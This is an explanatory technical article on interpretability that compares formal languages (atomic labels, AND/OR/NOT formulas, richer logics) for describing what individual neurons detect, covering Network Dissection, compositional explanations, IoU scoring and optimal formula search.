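# Formal languages for describing what neurons detect: expressiveness and readability

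## What it means to describe a neuron in a formal language

An artificial neural network is made up of many small components called neurons, or units, each of which turns an input into a number called its activation. In a network that classifies photographs of places, a neuron may have high activations wherever a photograph shows water. In a network that compares sentences, a neuron may have high activations whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Interpretability research studies what trained networks compute, and one of its aims is to describe such behaviour in words. A description in a formal language uses a fixed vocabulary of basic concepts ("water", "river", "blue") and a fixed set of operators that combine them, such as AND, OR and NOT. Fixed rules determine where a description is true, so a computer can test a great many candidates by comparing where each one holds with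 where the neuron's activation is high.

The usual alternative to a formal language is free natural language, where a language model reads the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a phrase about them. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) object in *Semantic Regexes* that such phrases are often wordy, ambiguous and inconsistent, which makes them hard to compare or combine. Formal languages avoid some of these problems, but a description can express only what the vocabulary and operators allow. A single label is easy to read but often fits the neuron poorly, while a formula of ten concepts may fit better but take some effort to decipher.

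### From activations to a mask

The simplest of these languages has a vocabulary and no operators. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used it to give each neuron of an image classifier one atomic concept, and later work has kept most of its procedure. The procedure starts with a probing dataset, a collection of annotated images used to compare neurons with concepts. The paper's dataset, Broden, merges several older collections and has labels for 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

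Each concept thus has a mask, a yes or no for every pixel, and the neuron needs one too. Bau and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which a neuron has a grid of activations for each image, one per region. For each neuron, they collected these activations over the entire dataset and found the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. They then enlarged the coarse grid to the size of the image by interpolation and marked every pixel at or above T as one on which the neuron "fires".

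Two masks of the same shape are easy to compare. If N is the set of pixels on which the neuron fires and C the set that the concept covers, their intersection over union is

IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|,

the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 when the masks coincide and 0 when they do not touch. Bau and colleagues added up both counts over the dataset before dividing, and for each concept used only images with at least one label of the same category. The neuron received the concept with the highest IoU, and they called it a detector for that concept if the score was above 0.04.

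That looks like a very low bar, partly because the threshold limits the neuron's mask to 0.5% of all locations. A concept that covers 5% of all locations therefore cannot score above 0.005/0.05 = 0.10, even if the neuron fires only within it. The units shown on Bau and colleagues' project page for concepts such as "house", "dog" and "train" score roughly 0.09 to 0.29.

The threshold also means that the label describes only the neuron's strongest responses. The other 99.5% of locations matter only as places where the label should be false. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that moving the threshold changes the description. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and described each range separately. One neuron responded to streets in every range, in increasingly specific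 settings as the activation rose. Another had the labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges, which no single threshold would have shown.

To test whether the labels agree with what people see, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per neuron, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They restricted the comparison to neurons that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the weak first-layer result to the vocabulary, because the colours and textures in Broden suited only a minority of the early neurons. A neuron that detects a clear concept will still score badly if nobody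 annotated that concept.

They also tested whether it makes sense to describe neurons one at a time. They replaced the 256 neurons of that last layer with random mixtures of those neurons, chosen so that the layer as a whole kept the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. At least in that network, individual neurons match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

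### An invented example

The pixel counts here are invented. A neuron fires on 100 pixels of a small probing dataset, and three descriptions compete for it.

| Description | Pixels covered | Shared with the neuron | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 150 | 60 | 190 | 0.32 |
| water OR river | 190 | 85 | 205 | 0.41 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 140 | 80 | 160 | 0.50 |

"OR river" adds 40 pixels, and the neuron fires on 25 of them. "AND NOT blue" then removes 50 pixels, and the neuron fires on only five of those. Both steps raise IoU. Adding pixels raises IoU if the ratio of pixels where the neuron fires to pixels where it doesn't is higher among them than the current IoU (here 25/15 against 0.32). Removing pixels raises it if that ratio is lower than the current IoU (5/45 against 0.41).

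The numbers above are invented, but the last formula is the one Mu and Andreas (2020) found for unit 483 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another image classifier. Their paper, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the procedure of Bau and colleagues from single labels to formulas. Real scores are much lower. The best single label for each of that layer's 512 neurons had an average IoU of 0.059.

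Dividing by the union penalizes descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of the pictures on which the neuron fires that the description covers, gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". Precision, the share of the described pictures on which the neuron fires, gives "dog" the same perfect score as "pet". Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" alone at the top, with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests, which check whether a score drops when a concept becomes far too narrow or far too broad. Of 18 measures, five passed both: IoU, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area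 under the precision-recall curve. They regard passing as only a minimum requirement.

### Why a larger language never fits worse

In the example, the fit improved with every operator. It could not have got worse, provided one always keeps the best description found. If language B contains every description in language A, the best description in A is also available in B, so the best score in B is at least as high. This holds for any neuron and any measure of fit, as long as the mask and the dataset stay the same. Length limits work the same way. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, define the candidates as all formulas of at most n concepts, so each limit includes all the shorter formulas. However, the argument concerns the best attainable fit. A search that covers only part of the language, such as the beam search used in most of this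 work, may miss it.

A larger language is not better just because it is guaranteed to match a neuron at least as well as a smaller one it contains. If every pixel in the dataset had its own name, a language with OR could match any neuron perfectly, but the description would only list the places where the neuron fired. Nobody could use that list to predict what the neuron will do on a new image.

Less extreme languages have the same problem in a milder form, because the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them fits by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far the fit on a probing dataset can stray from the fit on all inputs of the same kind. For IoU their limit on the gap is

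√( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2m ),

where |C| is the number of candidate descriptions, m the number of examples on which the neuron or the description is active, and δ the risk of error one accepts. Take m = 200 and δ = 0.05. With the 1,105 single concepts that Mu and Andreas used, the gap can be as large as 0.16. Formulas of up to three concepts number about 12 billion, by the count that La Rosa and Gilpin give, and for them it can reach 0.26. The whole improvement in the invented example, from 0.32 to 0.50, would fit inside that.

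These are worst cases. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and Yan and colleagues concede that it does not account for how concepts relate to one another ("A OR B" and "B OR A" count as two of the 12 billion). Real probing datasets also have far more than 200 active pixels. However, the theorem assumes independent examples, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. As a practical remedy, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on data that was not used to find it.

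IoU has a further problem that held-out data does not remove. By the rule about hits and misses, a description with an IoU of 0.059 improves when it gains a concept with more than about one hit to every 17 misses, so the score can rise even if the neuron is inactive on about 94% of the new pixels. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, complain that longer formulas score higher "by design". In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula had a higher IoU than the single label for 99.8% of neurons. Makinwa and colleagues proposed measuring detection accuracy instead, which is the share of images containing the described thing in which the neuron fires on it. By this measure, the single label scored higher for 56% of the neurons in ResNet-18, but the formula scored higher for 61% of those in AlexNet.

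Detection accuracy is close to the precision of the pet example, and precision favours descriptions that are too narrow, so this result is not neutral evidence for short labels. It does show that the advantage of longer formulas depends heavily on the measure. La Rosa and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks, whose neurons have learned nothing, and it still returned formulas, typically unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". Some formula always fits best, so finding one is not by itself evidence that the neuron has learned a concept.

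### What a formula is true of

So far every formula has been true or false of a pixel, but a formula can also be true or false of a whole image, and this choice changes what the operators mean. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) follows earlier work on images and computes AND, OR and AND NOT bit by bit on the masks, so "horse AND brown" covers the pixels that belong to a horse and are brown. Applied to whole images, the same formula covers every image that contains a horse and something brown, such as an image of a white horse behind a brown fence.

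The meaning of NOT also depends on whether a formula describes pixels or whole images. At a pixel, "water AND NOT blue" picks out the green or grey parts of a lake. For a whole image, it requires that nothing in the picture be blue, so a clear sky makes it false. Some formulas are useful only for pixels or only for images. Hardly any pixel belongs to both a horse and a fence, so "horse AND fence" matches almost no pixels, but it matches plenty of images. Scene labels are different because they apply to every pixel of an image, so "street AND person" at a pixel means the people in street scenes.

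Whether a formula describes pixels, whole images, or something else depends on the annotations and the method. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) presents INVERT, which also searches for combinations of concepts. Its atomic concepts come from dataset labels, and as *CoSy* (2024) points out, it needs no outlines of objects within the image. Its formulas describe whole images. Mu and Andreas used pixels for their image classifier, but for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, their formulas describe pairs of sentences. Such a formula can require "man" in the first sentence AND NOT "man" in the second. For language models, the thing described is often a token (a word or part of one), and for networks that process graphs, it can be a node.

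The choice between pixels and images also affects the score. An IoU computed over pixels gives more weight to one horse that fills the frame than to a dozen in the distance, whereas an IoU computed over images counts each photograph once. The two scores are therefore not comparable, even for the same neuron and formula.

Neither reading of "horse AND brown" quite means that an image contains a brown horse, which is probably what a person would want to say. Expressing that requires applying both concepts to the same object and relating the image to that object. AND, OR and NOT cannot do this unless someone adds "brown horse" to the vocabulary as a separate concept.

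### Expressiveness, succinctness and readability

A language's expressiveness is the range of distinctions it can state. A language with no way to say "contains a brown horse" falls short in this respect. One can test expressiveness by taking two things, one that a neuron fires on and one that it doesn't, and checking whether any description in the language, however long, separates them. If the language only combines labels with AND, OR and NOT, no formula can distinguish two pixels with exactly the same labels.

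Succinctness is how short a description of a given behaviour can be. In work on automated reasoning, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) compare more than a dozen ways of writing formulas in propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT, in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*. The languages they rank can all express every propositional statement, but some need far longer formulas than others. Consider the condition that an odd number of four concepts holds. Written as a list of alternatives, it takes eight alternatives with four conditions each, and every further concept doubles the number of alternatives. Adding an operator for "exactly one of the two" doesn't let the language express anything new, but it shortens the formula so that each concept needs to appear only once.

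Darwiche and Marquis call one language at least as succinct as another if there is a single polynomial p such that every sentence of size s in the second has an equivalent of size at most p(s) in the first. Under this definition, a language that cannot express some sentence of the other fails automatically, however short its own sentences are. *An extended Knowledge Compilation Map* (2021), which deals with languages for stating preferences, uses a finer definition that separates succinctness from expressiveness. Description languages for neurons differ widely in what they can express, so it is fair to compare lengths only on behaviour that both languages can describe.

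Readability, meaning how accurately and quickly a person can tell from a description what will activate the neuron, has no such definition. Darwiche and Marquis separate languages that people should be able to read and write "with some ease" from those meant for computers, but they do not formally define the difference. Length is a poor measure of readability. One of the formulas that Mu and Andreas found reads "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It has only three concepts joined by OR, but few readers would guess that the neuron responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A list of eight kinds of sports ground is longer and probably much easier to understand. Readability can only be measured by testing descriptions on people.

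The table lists the main languages researchers have tried, roughly from least to most expressive. Patterns for text fall outside this order. The examples are illustrative.

| Language | Typically true of | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic labels | a pixel or an image | water | a vocabulary |
| Propositional formulas | a pixel, an image or a pair of sentences | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | AND, OR and NOT |
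| Class expressions with roles | an image or another whole with parts | an image that contains a brown horse | relations ("roles") such as "contains" |
| First-order rules | a node in a graph | a node with two neighbours that are linked to each other | variables, which can refer back to the same thing |
| Structured text patterns | a stretch of text | a colour word, then "and" or "or", then a colour word | word order, word forms and context |

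Class expressions come from description logic, a family of logics that define classes of things by other classes and by relations between things. If the first four languages share a vocabulary and describe the same kind of thing, each can express everything the previous one can, so the best attainable fit cannot get worse from one row to the next. This guarantee often doesn't apply in practice, because the vocabulary, the dataset or the kind of thing described changes along with the language. It also doesn't cover text patterns such as the semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues, who deliberately made their language narrower than natural language so that each description would have an explicit meaning.

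## Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

A single label fits a neuron poorly if the neuron responds to several things, or to only one variety of the thing the label names. To handle both cases, Mu and Andreas kept the masks and IoU score of Network Dissection but searched for the best combination of concepts instead of the best single one.

### The formulas and the search

Two rules define the language. Every atomic concept is a formula, and applying an operator to formulas gives another formula. For example, "water" and "river" are formulas, so "water OR river" is too. Operators also apply to formulas that already contain operators, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so formulas can be arbitrarily long.

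There are infinitely many possible formulas, so Mu and Andreas set a maximum length and used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates. The search first scores every atomic concept against the neuron's mask and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of those ten with every concept in the vocabulary, using each operator, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. Each further round adds one more concept, up to the maximum length. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each one (OR, AND, AND NOT), a round scores about 33,000 formulas.

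A concept that is useless alone can still improve a formula. For unit 483, the neuron for water that isn't blue, the paper reports an IoU of 0.14 for "water" and 0.08 for "river". Joining them with OR gives 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" gives 0.16 (another figure in the paper has 0.13 for the same formula). "NOT blue" alone scores 0.004. Any description that covers nearly everything must score about that, because the neuron fires on only 0.5% of pixels.

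Beam search can miss the best formula, because a combination that would have led to it two rounds later may drop out of the top ten. La Rosa and Gilpin found that, when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not the best available.

Adding one concept at a time also rules out some formulas. In their introduction, Mu and Andreas imagine a neuron for "dog faces, cat bodies, and car windows". Even the dog and cat part of this requires "(dog AND face) OR (cat AND body)", where OR joins two compounds. The search cannot produce this formula or any equivalent, at any length. In any formula the search builds, the last concept added can by itself settle whether the formula is true. After "OR cat", for example, the formula is true of every cat, and after "AND NOT cat" it is false of every cat. No single concept can settle "(dog AND face) OR (cat AND body)". The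 search therefore covers only part of what the language can express.

### Fit at different lengths

Mu and Andreas tried the method on a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes from Places365, a large set of photographs of places. They described the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer. Their probing dataset was ADE20K, whose 1,105 concepts cover scenes, objects, parts and colours. Mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. It rose little with longer formulas, so they used ten-concept formulas for the rest of their analysis of this network.

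A score of 0.099 is still low. For every pixel the formula and the neuron share, about nine belong to only one of them. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that much of the neurons' behaviour remains unexplained, possibly because of noisy activations, mistakes by the neurons or concepts missing from the annotations.

Most of the improvement in IoU comes from the first few concepts. An appendix lists neurons in numerical order, without selecting good examples. Across 35 of them, the average IoU is 0.055 with one concept, 0.082 with three and 0.095 with ten. The first two extra concepts add about 0.013 each, and the other seven about 0.002 each. For unit 29, "house" alone scores 0.088, "house OR porch OR town house" scores 0.092, and a ten-concept formula scores 0.093. To gain that last 0.001, the longest formula excludes plants, alleys, stairs, dachas and general stores, among other things. It also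 excludes "building facade", although Mu and Andreas summarize the neuron as one for house facades. A reader who studied the long formula closely might well understand the neuron less well than one who saw only "house".

### One neuron at three lengths

Unit 106 gains much more. Its best single label is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The label is easy to read but misleading, because someone who knew only this label would not expect the neuron to fire on a tennis court, as it does.

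The three-concept formula "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" scores 0.12. A reader can now guess that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, but the formula covers only the three types it lists.

The ten-concept formula scores 0.17. It adds batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and it excludes football fields and railings. The longer list strengthens the guess about sports grounds, and a reader could not have inferred the exception for football fields from the shorter formula. The exclusion of railings is harder to interpret. Scene labels cover the whole photograph, so excluding railings may only remove objects around the ground.

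The longer formula is also easier to misread. In the main text, Mu and Andreas print it without the brackets that group its parts. By convention, AND binds more tightly than OR, so a logician would read the exclusions as applying only to badminton courts. But the exclusions apply to all eight grounds, because the search attaches each new concept to the whole formula built so far.

Even with brackets, a reader has to keep track of the order in which concepts are added and excluded. Mu and Andreas describe unit 3 as detecting screens, and the score of its formula rises from 0.094 with "auditorium" to 0.230 with ten concepts. The longer formula excludes floors from auditoriums and cinemas and then adds "lecture room", so it covers the floor of a lecture room but not the floor of an auditorium. It also excludes ceilings twice, and the earlier exclusion doesn't change where the formula is true.

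Exceptions in a formula are also weaker evidence than they seem that a neuron ignores the excluded concept. Mu and Andreas conclude that unit 106 detects sports fields except football fields. But by the rule about hits and misses, removing pixels from a formula with an IoU of 0.17 raises the IoU whenever the neuron fires on fewer than about one in seven of those pixels. Over the whole dataset, the neuron fires on one pixel in 200. It could therefore fire on football fields more than 20 times as often as on an average pixel, and the search would still exclude them. The formula supports only the conclusion that the neuron fires less on football fields than on the other sports fields.

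Longer formulas also make neurons look more different. With single labels, 15 neurons share "pool table" and 12 share "house", and only 42% of the labels occur once. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas occur once, and with ten they all do. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of significant specialization. Some of this variety must come from the number of formulas available. For example, three neurons have "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as different formulas but may well describe nearly the same behaviour.

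### What people made of the formulas

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand to find out whether the formulas describe coherent concepts. They judged that 88 neurons (69%) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

Of the 88 neurons, 50 were abstractions that group concepts with obviously related names, such as a neuron for towers. Another 28 fired on things that look alike but have unrelated names. The remaining 10 were specializations, which narrow a concept with AND NOT. The table gives examples, shortened to three concepts.

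| Judgement | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction, related words | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower | 0.06 |
| Abstraction, related words | sink OR bathtub OR toilet | 0.16 |
| Abstraction, unrelated words | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | 0.12 |
| Abstraction, unrelated words | ball pit OR orchard OR bounce game | 0.12 |
| Specialization | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.13 |
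| Specialization | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.15 |
| Polysemantic | bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront | 0.08 |
| Polysemantic | operating room OR castle OR bathroom | 0.05 |

The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" stands in, inaccurately, for the missing label "vertical rails". It also covers the wheels of the bus and leaves out rails on any other object.

One remedy is to add the missing concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* makes this easy by using a segmentation model to mark any concept the user names, so nobody has to annotate images by hand. In one case, the search had labeled a neuron "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. After the user added concepts for shops and shop windows, the search selected some of them and the score rose. If an added concept does not fit the neuron, the search does not select it. Rails may be harder to add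 than shops, because according to the paper, segmentation models still handle visual patterns badly, as their developers have concentrated on objects.

### One abstraction or several triggers

An OR formula is true wherever at least one of its alternatives is true. It therefore picks out the same set of pixels whether the neuron responds to something the alternatives share or to each of them separately. Mu and Andreas judged that "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes one visual property and that "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" describes several unrelated triggers, but the two formulas have the same form.

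IoU also cannot distinguish a formula for one concept from a formula for several unrelated ones, since it only compares sets of pixels. In the table, a polysemantic formula (bakeries, bank vaults and shopfronts) scores higher than the one for towers.

The difference matters for predicting how the neuron will respond to a new image. A reader who takes the cradle formula to mean "vertical rails" will expect the neuron to fire on a garden fence, but a reader who takes it as three separate triggers will not. The formula alone doesn't show which reading is right, but showing the network rails on objects other than cradles, buses and fire escapes would test them.

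A longer list of concepts sometimes helps, as with unit 106, where each added ground supports the idea that the neuron detects sports grounds. For unit 16, a longer list undermines the simple interpretation. The three-concept formula lists an ice rink, an indoor basketball court and a martial arts gym, which suggests a neuron for indoor sports. The ten-concept formula adds a windmill, a hangar, a fire escape and a subway corridor, and Mu and Andreas class the neuron as polysemantic. IoU rises from 0.064 to 0.112 with the longer formula, so the indoor sports interpretation left out much of what the neuron detects.

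Adding more concepts cannot resolve every case, because a person must still judge what things have in common. Mu and Andreas describe unit 21 as polysemantic, responding to both bookcases and fire stations. Its longer formula also includes "garage door", and another inspector might see rows of panels in both shelves and garage doors and conclude that the unit detects an abstraction.

La Rosa and colleagues repeated the exercise on 128 random neurons, counting a neuron as coherent only if its formulas for all five activation ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this stricter criterion. They call the evaluation subjective and the numbers only an indication. It seems right to treat the original 31% the same way.

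### Formulas about pairs of sentences

Mu and Andreas's second experiment was on natural language inference, where a network decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had shown that such networks often rely on shallow cues in the wording, and the formulas might reveal those cues in individual neurons. The network they examined turns each sentence into a list of numbers, combines the two lists and passes the result through two layers of 1,024 neurons. They described the neurons in the second layer, using 10,000 sentence pairs as the probing dataset.

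The vocabulary has just over 4,000 concepts. Most have the form "this word occurs in the premise" or "this word occurs in the hypothesis", for each of the 2,000 most common words. Each part of speech, such as noun or adjective, also has one concept for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Four more concepts apply when the word overlap between the two sentences exceeds 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%.

Besides AND, OR and NOT, the language has an operator called NEIGHBORS, meant for neurons that respond to groups of words with similar meanings. It finds the five words closest to a given word in GloVe, a table of numerical word representations in which words with similar uses lie close together. NEIGHBORS(couch) is true of a sentence if any of those five words occurs in it. The operator abbreviates an OR of five words, so it shortens formulas but doesn't let the language express anything new, as long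 as the five words are in the vocabulary. However, it can make formulas harder to read. The formula for unit 133 begins with NEIGHBORS(couch), applied to the hypothesis, and readers can't tell exactly which words that covers without looking them up.

Mu and Andreas also defined "firing" differently here. A neuron fires on a pair whenever its activation is above zero, and they left out neurons that fired on fewer than 500 of the 10,000 pairs. The scores are therefore higher than those in the vision experiment, and the two sets of scores can't be compared.

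Many of the formulas do describe shallow cues. Unit 99 fires mainly when more than 75% of the words overlap, and it pushes the network towards "entailment". Unit 15 fires when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and it pushes towards "contradiction". Unit 870 responds to gender words. With P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, its formula is equivalent to

(((P:man AND NOT H:man) OR H:eating) AND NOT P:woman) OR H:dancing,

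with an IoU of 0.123. The core of it is that the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't, and the neuron favours "contradiction" in that case.

This formula fails on one of the sentence pairs printed beside it. The premise is about "a guy" pointing at a blackberry, and the hypothesis is about a woman tearing down a display. The neuron is strongly active, but the formula is false because the word "man" does not occur. A person who reads the formula loosely, as "a man in the premise but not in the hypothesis", would predict this case correctly, but a program that applies it literally would not.

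Unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, far above the others, yet Mu and Andreas mark its meaning as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and rules out "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the hypothesis. Nearly every pair meets those conditions. A description that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron fires, so the high score may mainly reflect how often this neuron fires.

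In the vision network, adding concepts beyond ten improved the fit only slightly, but here the fit was still rising past length 30. This rise has at least two possible causes. The neurons may respond to many different words, or some of the words may fit these 10,000 pairs by chance. A formula of 30 words and exceptions is hardly readable. Mu and Andreas present five-concept formulas for people to read and consider them already useful.

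### Fit and accuracy

Mu and Andreas tested whether neurons that a formula fits well are also useful for the task. For each neuron, they measured how often the whole network correctly classified the inputs on which the neuron fired. They then correlated this accuracy with the neuron's IoU.

Better descriptions of neurons (higher IoU) were associated with higher accuracy in the vision network (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts) but lower accuracy in the inference network (r = -0.60, with formulas of up to three). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with IoU, about 10% in vision and 36% in inference.

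Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite signs of the correlations to the vocabularies. People annotated scenes with the objects and parts that matter for recognizing them, so a neuron that matches those labels has probably learned something useful. Checking for a few words isn't enough to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that is described well by a simple rule about words has probably picked up a coincidence in the training data, such as the link between "sleeping" and contradiction. The negative correlation is also strongest for short formulas, as expected if it comes from crude rules.

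This is plausible, but the correlations do not establish it, because the analysis does not control for how often neurons fire. A neuron that fires often can get a high IoU from a nearly empty formula, as unit 473 does. The paper's more general point seems safe, that a high IoU is not in itself a sign of a good neuron, since IoU measures agreement with the concepts someone chose to include.

### Changing an input to test a formula

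A correlation between a neuron and a formula doesn't show whether the network's decision depends on what the formula describes. Mu and Andreas therefore picked neurons strongly connected to a certain class and edited inputs to switch those neurons on or off. One neuron that contributes to "swimming hole" fires for water that isn't blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", both in ResNet-18 and in several other networks. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", because a neuron that supports "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. Other networks did not make this mistake. For the inference network, they changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". As expected from the formula for a neuron that detects "nobody" in the hypothesis, the network's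 prediction switched to "contradiction", although the premise does not contradict the new sentence.

These tests give better evidence than overlap alone because each formula led to a prediction that could have failed. But there are few tests, and Mu and Andreas report no success rate. An appendix shows that some results depend on the size and position of the pasted image. Pasting a cradle into a street to get "fire escape" is among the less reliable tests.

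The cradle test also doesn't resolve the ambiguity of the OR, because "cradle" is already in the formula. An unlisted object with vertical rails would have been more informative. Mu and Andreas present the method as accessible to end users, but no end users took part, and a reviewer listed this among the paper's weaknesses.

### What the operators leave out

No formula can separate pixels with the same labels, so the language cannot distinguish a lamp hanging above a table from an identically labelled lamp standing beside one. Likewise, every formula in the language for sentences treats "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" alike, because they contain the same words and parts of speech. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to later work.

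## Vocabulary, length limit and search

Two people who describe the same neuron with the same three operators can get different formulas. One may have a longer list of concepts, allow longer formulas or use a more thorough search. They may also count different activations as firing or score candidate formulas differently.

La Rosa and Gilpin isolated the effect of the search by building an algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU and comparing its results with those of beam search, which Mu and Andreas had used.

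### How many formulas there are

La Rosa and Gilpin count the formulas that follow two rules: no concept occurs twice, and each new concept attaches to the whole formula built so far. Their version of Broden has 1,198 concepts. With the operators OR, AND and AND NOT and a limit of three concepts, the number of formulas is

1,198 + 3 × 1,198 × 1,197 + 9 × 1,198 × 1,197 × 1,196 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰.

The length limit affects the number of possible formulas much more than the size of the vocabulary does. With a limit of three concepts, doubling the vocabulary would multiply the number of formulas by about eight, but allowing a fourth concept would multiply it by almost 3,600. With ten concepts, the length Mu and Andreas chose for their image classifier, there are about 10³⁵ formulas.

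Scoring every formula is impractical even with a limit of three concepts. In the experiments on Broden, ordinary beam search took about 0.11 seconds per formula, and at that pace scoring them all for a single neuron would take more than 50 years. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate 400 million hours, or about 45,000 years. That seems too high, because their estimate appears to allow 0.005 seconds for each elementary operation, although they give 0.005 seconds as the time per formula.

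### Discarding formulas without scoring them

The algorithm avoids most of this work by calculating how good a formula could possibly become. Call a pixel a hit if the formula covers it and the neuron fires there, and a miss if the formula covers it and the neuron doesn't fire. Then

IoU = hits / (pixels on which the neuron fires + misses).

The first term of the denominator is the same for every formula, so only hits and misses need estimating. For pixels with a single label, the effect of each operator can be computed exactly. OR adds the counts of the two sides, AND removes all such pixels, and AND NOT keeps the left side's count unchanged. For pixels with several labels, the counts for individual concepts only give a range. In an example from La Rosa and Gilpin's conference slides, "dog" and "white" have two hits each on such pixels. "Dog OR white" then has at least two hits, if both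 concepts hit the same two pixels, and at most four.

Such limits let the search discard formulas without scoring them. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels and the search has already found a formula with an IoU of 0.30. "Lamp" has 20 hits, and the two concepts with the most hits have 150 and 120. A formula of three concepts that starts with "lamp" can therefore have at most 290 hits, so its IoU can't exceed 0.29 even with no misses. The search can discard all the formulas that start with "lamp", nearly 13 million of them.

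La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm calculates an upper and a lower limit for every starting concept and always continues with the candidate that has the highest upper limit. It drops a candidate as soon as its upper limit falls below the lower limit of another. Since the upper limits are never too low, it never drops the best formula. For the average ResNet neuron on Broden, the algorithm estimated limits for about 128 million candidates, less than 1% of the total, and calculated the exact IoU of only 47.

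The table gives average times per neuron for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, with up to three concepts. The guided beam search uses similar estimates but still keeps only five candidates per round.

| Probing dataset | Concepts | Possible formulas | Original beam search | Guided beam search | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlaps | 126,000 | 2.8 s | 0.17 s | 0.08 s |
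| ADE20K | 847, no overlaps | 5.5 billion | 450 s | 12 s | 91 s |
| Broden | 1,198, many overlaps | 15.4 billion | 5,929 s | 123 s | 5,768 s |

On Broden, the optimal search takes about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search. A layer of 512 neurons would take 34 days on one machine, compared with less than a day for the guided beam search. The optimal search is slowest for neurons that no formula fits well, because no formula stands out enough to rule out the rest. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for these neurons, since finding the best of several bad descriptions is of little use.

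"Optimal" here means best among the formulas that the vocabulary and length limit allow. A formula such as "(dog AND face) OR (cat AND body)" exceeds the length limit, so this search cannot find it either. Searching for long formulas is also impractical, because the more concepts the search may still add, the closer every upper limit comes to 1.

### What the better search changes

On Broden, the optimal search returned a different formula from beam search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in the deeper DenseNet-161. La Rosa and Gilpin report 26% for EfficientViT, a more recent network, in their slides. The problem is hard because concepts overlap. If they didn't, AND would match nothing and AND NOT would remove nothing, so only OR would be useful. The beam in these tests was half as wide as Mu and Andreas's, and a wider one would probably have missed fewer of the best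 formulas.

The improvement in fit is small. Among neurons for which the two formulas differ, mean IoU rises from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet, and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, the gain is less than 0.001 in each network.

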